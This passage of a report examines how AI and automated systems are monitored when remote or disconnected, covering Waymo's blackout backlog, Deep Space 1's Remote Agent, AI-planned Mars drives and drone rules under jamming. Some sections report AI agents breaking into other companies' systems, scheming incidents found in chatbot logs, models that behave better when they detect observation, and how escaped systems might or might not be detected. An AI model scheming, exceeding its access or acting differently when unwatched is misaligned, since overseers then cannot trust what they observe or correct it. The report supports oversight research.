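Distance makes some of the six harder to monitor than others. A program on the clinic's laptop can measure response times and crashes without a network connection. Checking functionality requires correct answers to compare against, which the clinic may be able to supply itself. Large-scale impacts are much harder to detect, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible at any one site, and nobody can combine records that never leave the sites.

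Several of the barriers that Rao and colleagues describe are worse for distant systems. Logs are scattered across machines, and communication delays make it impossible to record what many agents are doing at the same moment. Developers often don't know how customers use a model unless the customers monitor and report it. One attendee asked how anyone could monitor an air-gapped system securely, but Rao and colleagues offer no method. Other attendees didn't know what they were supposed to do after finding an anomaly.

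One attendee called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring can cover hardware, prompts, a model's internal computations and its outputs. It catches some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations. The developer sees results from a downloaded copy only if whoever runs it installs these monitors and passes the results on.

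NIST's findings carefully record what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how often each difficulty occurs. The staff sorted comments from notes and chat logs into themes. Attendees may have mentioned a problem often because they had been thinking about it recently, and people who run disconnected systems may have been poorly represented.

### Does being near mean being able to see?

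A developer may not promptly notice a problem even in a system that it runs itself. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It did not learn until August of a June incident involving access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI could hardly expect to notice such problems sooner on a customer's disconnected server.

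An organisation may also not know which AI systems its own employees use. Rao and colleagues note that employees with access to approved tools sometimes use personal accounts instead. Bollinger and colleagues explain that when a vendor builds an agent into a product for hundreds of companies, each company sees a filtered record of its own activity, and only the vendor can see a pattern across all of them.

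Bollinger and colleagues' main question was what outsiders can detect, such as researchers or public bodies with no access to a system's internal records. Their summary states that outsiders can detect less as an agent moves from the cloud to a hybrid arrangement and then to a fully local one. In the hybrid arrangement, the agent's software runs on the customer's machine but sends each reasoning step to a model in the cloud. Their detailed analysis is less tidy, and suggests that what people can see depends on who they are as well as on where the agent runs:

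| Where the agent runs | Developer of the model | Customer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Requests to the model, unless the customer has switched logging off | Logs of the agent's actions | Almost nothing, unless records leak |
| Hybrid | Requests to the model, on the same condition | Actions on its own machines | Connections to the model's provider |
| Fully local | Nothing | Whatever it chooses to record | Close to nothing |

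An outsider may find a hybrid agent easier to detect than one entirely in the cloud, because the hybrid agent's connections to the provider cross a network that others can observe. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic the most reliable method available today. But ordinary programmers produce the same kind of traffic all day, so an agent would stand out only if the amount or timing was very unusual. Another interviewee, a security engineer, said that years of attempts to automatically flag abnormal behaviour on servers had never really worked.

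The analysis by Bollinger and colleagues is exploratory. They interviewed 14 experts, four of them for the chapter on digital traces, and did not test their methods on real incidents of lost control. The methods are also meant to detect systems that have escaped human control, which may leave different traces from a model that has only become inaccurate, such as a diagnostic model that starts missing malaria but sends no unusual traffic.

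People who use a system can report problems that don't show up in network traffic. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analysed more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals while avoiding human oversight. There were 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. These incidents are useful evidence that such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but they can't show how often, because people post the conversations that surprise them and nobody knows how many they don't post. For a fully local agent, a report from somebody who has dealt with it may be the only outside sign that anything went wrong.

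The customer is often better placed to judge how well a model works than the developer or an outsider. Staff at a hospital with an air-gapped server can compare the model's answers with what happened to the patients, while a developer with a log of every request may never learn the outcomes. The hospital still has to employ someone to make the comparison. Naveed and colleagues found that skill gaps and unclear responsibilities were among the most frequently reported obstacles to monitoring, appearing in 30 of their 94 sources.

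### Watched and unwatched conditions

A developer that can't observe a distant copy of a model might study a connected copy instead, which assumes that the two behave alike. Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. If a model behaved better whenever it detected signs of observation, records from a closely watched trial would describe only its watched behaviour, and collecting more of them would make the developer more confident without making its estimate less biased. A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge, and a model may also be wrong about whether anybody is watching. Even so, for a system that will work unobserved, a clean record from a supervised trial is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests.

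### Why customers withhold telemetry

Many customers could send telemetry but choose not to. A record that would help a developer find an error may contain details of a patient's illness, a client's legal problem or a company's unpublished plans. Rao and colleagues give the example of language models in therapy apps, whose logs would hold some of the most private things people write. The law may forbid an organisation from sharing such logs without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to pass information on. According to Bollinger and colleagues, some providers let these customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs completely. An armed force may have to keep secret even when and how often it uses a system.

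Even with names removed, timestamps and details of what an agent did can be enough to identify the person it was working for. In a village clinic, a patient's age, sex and diagnosis might be enough. Companies also have self-interested reasons for secrecy, such as limiting legal liability and protecting trade secrets, and they have little incentive to report embarrassing incidents.

Developers can ask for summaries instead of individual records, but a summary may omit the detail that explains a fault. Naveed and colleagues list detecting drift without exposing individual records as an open problem. Six of their sources address some aspect of privacy in monitoring, mostly by controlling and recording who can see the data once it is collected. These controls do little for a customer who objects to the collection itself.

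Customers could disclose much less if they did the checking themselves. A clinic that has compared 250 answers with its patients' outcomes needs to report only how many cases it checked and how many errors it found. These two numbers fit into a text message and reveal almost nothing about any patient. The developer would learn that the model had become less accurate, and could warn other clinics to check theirs. To find out why, the developer would need to know which answers were wrong, and the clinic would then have to decide how much to reveal about those patients.

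## What happens when remote human help runs short?

Some systems need a person's decision within seconds, long before a developer could study their records. A robotaxi that asks for remote assistance may stand in traffic until somebody answers. Remote assistance works well when few cars need it at once, but on the evening of 20 December 2025, many of the cars operated in San Francisco by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, needed it at the same time.

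### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation that Saturday cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

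Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

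Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest.

Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so the count can't be used as a failure rate at dark signals. One car could also stop several times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a later hearing, but that is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. The 96% is based only on how the stops ended, so a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove away would count as a success.

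*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Waymo cars also got in the way of three emergency responses:

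- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A fire crew heading for a fire in Chinatown shortly after 5:30 pm found a Waymo blocking the street. A dispatcher phoned the company at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

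City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). He texted her about the blocked fire truck at 5:46 pm, and she replied at 8:24 pm that all locations were clear.

### Where the city and Waymo disagree

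| Matter | Waymo | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| The first hours | No notable trouble at dark signals before about 5 pm | A car blocked fire crews at about 2:20 pm |
| The worst period | Requests surged from about 5 pm, and service stopped at about 5:55 pm | Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm |
| Cars that first responders moved | Two that it knows of | At least four |
| Data on long stops | Released totals, but treats the details as confidential | Wants the number, place and length of stops made public |
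| Lesson for the regulator | Nothing that needs new rules | Companies should have to write and test emergency plans |

The first two rows may not be contradictions. The car at the substation could have stopped for some reason other than a dark signal. Suspending service ends new rides, but cars already on the street still have to cross dark intersections to reach a depot. The dispute over data matters more, because nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the 1,593 stops did harm without knowing where each one happened and how long it lasted. The city's records are also incomplete, because its staff were busy with the emergency and many never wrote a report.

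The cause is also uncertain. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing and instead attributes the problem to slow answers to a large number of requests. Waymo could only count requests that reached it, so a complete loss of connection can't be the main explanation, though some cars may have lost theirs.

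### How a backlog grows

A service that normally answers in seconds can fall minutes behind when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, remote staff can answer 70 requests a minute and usually receive 40. After a blackout, 100 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
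|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 51 seconds |
| 5 | 150 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

If demand then drops back to 40 a minute, the staff will need another ten minutes to clear the backlog. They work at full speed throughout, and most of the cars get a correct answer. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a car already waiting doesn't send a second request.

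A manager who looks only at average daily demand could miss this risk. If a surge like this lasted an hour, demand over the whole day would still average 42.5 requests a minute, or 61% of what the staff can handle.

A shared pool of staff relies on different cars needing help at different times. If the 40 requests a minute were independent, more than 70 would arrive in a single minute only about once every four months, and the staff would catch up almost immediately. A blackout removes that protection because it makes all the cars request help at once. Adding more cars to the same city makes the surge larger, even if each car needs help less often on a normal day.

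Stationary cars can also create new requests. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking others. If one car can't move until another does, answering the blocked car's request first won't free it. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He labelled this speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to test it.

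When a shared cause disables many cars at once, the shortage can be of people to go to the cars rather than of remote advice. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Remote assistants can't recharge a battery, so these cars needed help on site.

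### How much help is there normally?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 vehicles in a fleet of 3,000 that provides over 400,000 rides a week. The staffing figure dates from February 2026, and the number on duty during the blackout may have been different.

An outsider can't judge from the ratio alone whether 70 agents are enough, because that also depends on how often the cars need help. Suppose each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. If every car needed help once an hour, 25 agents would be busy on average, and at six times an hour, 150 would be.

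No company has disclosed how often remote staff help its driverless vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey began an investigation by writing to seven American developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven declined to state the frequency, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, wrote only that it varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

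In its letter to Markey, Waymo calls the number a trade secret but says that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. This normally keeps the queue much shorter. It apparently helped less in the blackout, because Waymo's filing describes cars that wait at a dark signal until an agent responds.

Markey, a critic of the industry, emphasizes network delay in his report. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its agents in Arizona and Michigan and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey cites research indicating that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable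 limit for remote assistance.

The distinction matters because only a remote driver has to react to traffic. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says that its staff cannot drive its cars, except with a tool that moves a car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which it had used only in training. For a Waymo, moving every agent to the United States would save about a fifth of a second on each exchange. In the invented queue, a new request waited more than four minutes after ten minutes of surge, so how many agents are free matters far more here than how far away they are.

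Aurora requires its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote assistant fails to respond for any reason. Waymo's letter describes a similar response when a car loses its connection, but some cars in San Francisco stayed where they were when the connection worked and the answer was slow. A time limit on waiting would make a car respond to a slow answer as it does to a lost connection, provided that it can find somewhere to park without help. Systems with no remote helper need that ability from the start.

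### Can a car reject bad advice?

The companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, so an assistant's mistake should do no harm. A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

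On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash, and the National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined the probable cause.

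A car can reject advice more easily when its own sensors detect a problem with it. Waymo's letter gives the example of an agent who proposes a path while a cyclist is approaching. The car's sensors detect the cyclist, so it can delay the manoeuvre. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what it had detected, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A car may therefore be least able to reject advice when it most needs human help.

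Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed to the error. The agent was in the United States, so overseas staffing doesn't explain it. Waymo's software has also made the same error. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the federal road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known school-bus violations had happened after the company said it had fixed the problem. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

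### What Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for help less often. At the hearing in March 2026, it told the city's supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling urgent problems first. Each measure acts on a different part of the queue, and the table shows the effect each would have in the invented example.

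| Measure | What changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a surge | Staff start to respond sooner | Acting after two minutes leaves 60 cars waiting instead of 300 |
| Marking a blackout region | Fewer requests arrive | If demand falls from 100 to 60 a minute, no backlog forms |
| Urgent cases first | The order of answers | Ten cars blocking ambulances all get an answer within about nine seconds, and the others wait slightly longer |
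| Suspending the service | Fewer cars remain on the road to ask | The backlog shrinks as cars park or reach a depot |
| More staff | More answers a minute | 100 agents at the same speed could just keep up |

Marking the region is the most powerful of these measures because it prevents the requests. It also removes a safeguard, since a car that requests help less often will sometimes proceed where a person would have told it to wait. Waymo presumably judged that its cars now handle dark signals well enough, and 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence for this. But the measure only covers blackouts. An earthquake might leave rubble and broken water mains on the same street as dark signals, and the cars could then request help with those other hazards.

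The company did not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity for remote help, how many cars each agent serves in practice, or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, uses a more direct control that ties the size of its active fleet to the supply of remote help. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or passes work to another centre.

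Waymo has since begun to take cars off the road ahead of expected problems, with mixed results. During a storm on 18 November 2026, it ran fewer cars and suspended the service shortly after 11 am, but at least five cars had already stopped in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger described half an hour of failed attempts before staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane. The following Monday, Waymo suspended service at 4 am, before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping early reliably avoids a backlog, but only when someone can forecast its cause.

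Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Both spoke to Reuters, whose report Cyprus Mail published as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco wants such requirements to grow with the fleet. It also notes that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, so California's staged permits are somewhat useful here.

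The city also has evidence that the hotline was a problem before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, its dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totaling 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Waymo might have been better prepared in December if it had treated that afternoon as a test of its capacity.

### The limits of the helpers

Even with enough agents, the quality of their answers depends on how attentive they are. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks and training in managing fatigue. Waymo's typically work nine hours. They can log out when tired, they lose their certification immediately after a mistake, and they have to requalify every six months. These precautions are sensible, but we can't tell from them how often agents give wrong answers, or whether they do so more often late in a shift.

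Waymo's agents don't watch a car continuously. This spares them hours of watching a screen where nothing happens, which people do badly. But it also means an agent joins each scene without having seen what led up to it, and typically has only seconds to understand it.

Overtrust is harder to detect than tiredness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars send 1,000 proposals for approval and 990 are right. An agent who approves everything without looking will be 99% accurate and very fast, but will catch none of the ten errors. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, so this agent would do well on both. A supervisor who reviewed 50 of the answers at random would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors. Mixing in recorded cases where the car's proposal is known to be wrong would expose the problem much sooner.

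A backlog makes careful checking harder. In the queue example, 70 agents who spend a minute on each request could keep up with the surge by spending 42 seconds instead. Looking less closely would then be the quickest way to clear the streets, at a time when they are unusually dangerous.

People can also lose the skill that makes their help useful. The best recent field evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared examinations that the doctors carried out without the system before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of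 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the fall. These doctors were also doing the whole task themselves, whereas a remote assistant answers short questions about a scene. Still, the result supports the concern about lost skills raised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. As robotaxis improve, their assistants will get less practice with routine problems, and a larger share of the requests they receive will concern rare ones. Regular drills could replace some of that practice. San Francisco has asked the state to make companies join tabletop exercises with the city's emergency services, and road exercises when the city requests them.

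## How do systems built to work without a link stay safe?

A robotaxi that gets no answer can stand in the street until a technician arrives, but a spacecraft has to get through most emergencies before anyone on Earth knows about them. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance, so an operator waits at least 25 minutes to see the result of a command. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a one-way delay of about 20 minutes, which fits the distance in December 2025, when Mars was nearly on the far side of the Sun.

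Engineers can't steer a rover under these conditions, so they send it a plan and find out later how it went. Operators of mechanical hands with delayed controls similarly learned to move and then wait. If something goes wrong before the engineers hear back, the spacecraft has to protect itself.

### Safe mode

Most spacecraft do this by entering safe mode, in which they suspend their mission and only try to survive. The details vary, but a typical sequence is:

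1. On-board software finds a reading outside its permitted range, or notices that another program has stopped responding.
2. It cancels the rest of the current plan, which assumed a healthy spacecraft.
3. It switches off scientific instruments and anything else the spacecraft can survive without.
4. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun and keeps the batteries and electronics warm.
5. It turns an antenna towards Earth, often a slow one that works even when poorly aimed.
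6. It waits while engineers download its records, look for the cause and restart the equipment piece by piece.

The spacecraft doesn't need to identify what went wrong, because the same response suits most faults. It also has plenty of time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that a fault put the probe Deep Space 1 into its safe state on 6 May 1999, and that its team took about a week to recover it fully.

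### An AI program in charge of a spacecraft

Eleven days after that fault, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent take control of Deep Space 1. The operators gave it goals to reach within a certain period instead of a list of timed commands. One part turned the goals into a schedule, another carried it out, and a third compared the spacecraft's readings with the commands it had received to work out whether any equipment had failed. If the program couldn't repair a failed plan, it would abort the plan, try to put the spacecraft into a safe state and draw up a new plan. Unlike a language model, Remote Agent reasoned from rules and equipment models that engineers had written.

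The program could turn the spacecraft, photograph asteroids for navigation and run the ion engine. The mission's managers limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. They also didn't let the program switch off the camera, because they worried about the effect on the camera's temperature.

The experiment began on Monday 17 May. The team simulated a stuck camera switch, and Remote Agent correctly made a new plan to work around it. But at about 7 am on Tuesday, some 20 hours in, the engine was still running when the program should have stopped it. Two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock. Engineers on the ground saw that an expected event hadn't happened, requested more data from the program and then ended the experiment.

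By that afternoon they had found the programming error. It could cause a deadlock only when two events happened in a particular order, and that order had never occurred in thousands of chances on the ground. This record did not rule out a deadlock in flight, because even 3,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, and timing on the spacecraft may have differed from timing in the laboratory.

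The engineers wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. They ran a new six-hour experiment on Friday with the faulty program. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time, and prepared a procedure in case it did. The deadlock did not recur, but some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence, although its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong, an error that turned out to be harmless.

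JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) presented Remote Agent's brief operation of a spacecraft as proof that AI software can operate one millions of miles from Earth. Remote Agent handled the faults its developers had chosen to simulate, but two unplanned faults came from software errors that no scenario had included. When the program deadlocked, it couldn't recover on its own, so a system intended to work with little human help needed the link to Earth.

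The engineers could step in easily because they had put a separate, simpler program between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. This program carried all messages between the two and could cut Remote Agent off on a single command from Earth or from the spacecraft's own fault protection. Nayak and colleagues, who developed Remote Agent, say this design helped persuade the mission's managers to accept the software.

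### What testing could and couldn't find

The team had found and fixed over 800 bugs in Remote Agent in six months of testing on cheap simulators, some of which ran seven times faster than real time. The most realistic test machines were so slow and so much in demand that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore tested a wide range of faults on the simulators and used the realistic machines mainly to test normal operation.

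The testers missed some bugs because they made wrong assumptions. They assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. They also chose test cases that covered every pair of settings, but one failure depended on three at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn. With ten possible values for each setting, 100 well-chosen tests can cover every pair, but covering every combination of three takes 1,000.

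As Remote Agent's flight approached, the team became less willing to fix the bugs it found. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because each change would have needed more testing than there was time for. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the experiment so that the bug wouldn't matter. A developer preparing a disconnected system faces the same choice, but a system on a clinic's laptop may have to work for years instead of the days required of Remote Agent.

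### A language model plans a drive on Mars

For 28 years, human planners have drawn the routes of NASA's Mars rovers as a series of waypoints, fixed locations usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's language model Claude do this for the rover Perseverance. The model received orbital images and data on the ground's slope. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

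The language model ran on Earth, where engineers could check its output. Before sending the drive commands to the rover, they tested them on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. This check was meant to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, so the number of variables doesn't show how good the route was.

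JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover also building a height map of the ground ahead and evaluating several possible paths between waypoints. That drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 100 metres an hour, so the rover had much more time to detect a rock than a car does. Software called AEGIS also lets Perseverance and the older rover Curiosity choose rocks for their instruments to examine without waiting for a scientist, and a bad choice wastes a measurement but doesn't endanger the rover.

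In both successful drives, the model proposed a route, other software tested the commands, and the rover could still avoid obstacles on its own. This is a cautious way to use the model, but two drives are too few to show how often it would plan a dangerous drive.

### What the spacecraft have in common

Remote Agent and the rovers share four design rules.

| Design rule | Remote Agent | Perseverance's AI-planned drives |
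|---|---|---|
| A narrow task | Point, photograph, thrust and recover from equipment faults | Choose waypoints for one drive |
| Limits set in advance | About 12 hours of thrust; camera stays on | A format that the flight software accepts |
| Fault detection on board | Compares readings with expected results | Maps the ground ahead |
| A fallback state that is safe to stay in | Safe mode | Stop and wait |

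The rules depend on one another. Engineers can set useful limits only if the task is narrow enough that they know which actions it requires. Fault detection is much easier when a safe fallback exists, because a false alarm then wastes only time and the designers can make the detector sensitive. Deep Space 1 could tolerate losing a week to safe mode. If stopping were dangerous, its designers would have had to weigh the harm from missed faults against the harm from unnecessary stops.

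### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping in a harmless state, and fail-operational if it has to keep working despite the fault. The same machine may need both kinds of response. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, usually less time than a signal takes to reach Earth, and a spacecraft that suspended its plan halfway down would crash.

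| System | If it simply stops | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probe between planets | Little happens while it has power and heat | Wait for instructions |
| Spacecraft during landing | It crashes | Complete the landing |
| Car in a junction | It blocks others and may be hit | Reach a place to park |
| Aircraft in flight | It loses control or falls | Fly to a place where it can land |
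| Patient monitor | Staff may take silence for good news | Sound an alarm so that a nurse takes over |

Whether a fallback is safe depends on who is nearby as well as on the machine. A patient monitor can sound an alarm when it fails because a nurse is there to respond, but the same alarm would achieve nothing in an empty house. During December's blackout in San Francisco, stopping at a dark traffic light was reasonable for one self-driving car but a poor choice when hundreds did it.

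Keeping a system working is much harder than stopping it. A car that has to park needs working sensors, steering and brakes for perhaps another minute, when some of them may be faulty. Aircraft designers often install several computers and have them vote. If each of three computers has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three flights in a million. But the vote doesn't protect against a mistake in software that all three share.

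How long a fallback has to run also matters, because the longer it runs, the closer it comes to the original task and the less a simple design helps. A car's fallback can be much simpler than ordinary driving because it only has to work for a minute and can ignore the destination. An aircraft over an ocean may need its fallback for hours, in whatever weather it meets.

### When an opponent cuts the link

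Unlike spacecraft, armed drones face opponents who can jam their radio links and so decide when the fallback begins. If a drone abandons its mission whenever it loses contact, jamming is an easy defence against it. If it can instead choose its own targets, jamming might cause an attack that nobody decided on.

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not a model of tank in general. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

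The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, since cancelled, had an explicit rule for lost contact. If communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, were not allowed to select and engage targets that nobody had selected beforehand. People still cite this rule, but the 2023 version has no such sentence.

The 2023 text instead has a general rule for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon that can't stay within those limits would have to end the attack because it can't obtain input, but losing the link doesn't by itself require it to stop.

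| Class of weapon | May it continue without a link? | Does it need approval from senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Yes, towards a target that the operator selected | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can intervene | No specific rule; the general limits apply | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment; otherwise yes |
| Other autonomous | No specific rule; the general limits apply | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

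Removing the 2012 sentence probably changed less than it seems. That sentence had set a condition for approving a weapon through ordinary procedures. Under the 2023 text, a drone that begins to choose targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it would usually need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

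The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, rather than taking the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

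Military doctrine is also moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting principles from April 2026 that envisage AI starting actions while people monitor them. According to the principles, future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If the link were jammed, people couldn't monitor the weapon, so a weapon that depends on monitoring needs a separate rule for losing the link.

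Practice may also fall short of policy. Under the directive, senior officials can let the armed forces use an autonomous weapon only after verifying that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and inputs. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. The ten projects come from more than 300, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

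### Should a jammed weapon continue?

Both armies in the war in Ukraine jam drones heavily, so some Ukrainian attack drones carry terminal guidance software, which steers the drone in the last part of its flight. The pilot selects a target on a screen, and the software tracks it and flies the drone towards it even if the link fails. Under the American definitions, such a drone would be semi-autonomous. Developers have claimed that the software greatly increases the share of drones that hit their targets, but outsiders have little independent data to check this. Claims that drones have found and chosen their own targets are even harder to confirm, because wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target.

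Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment.

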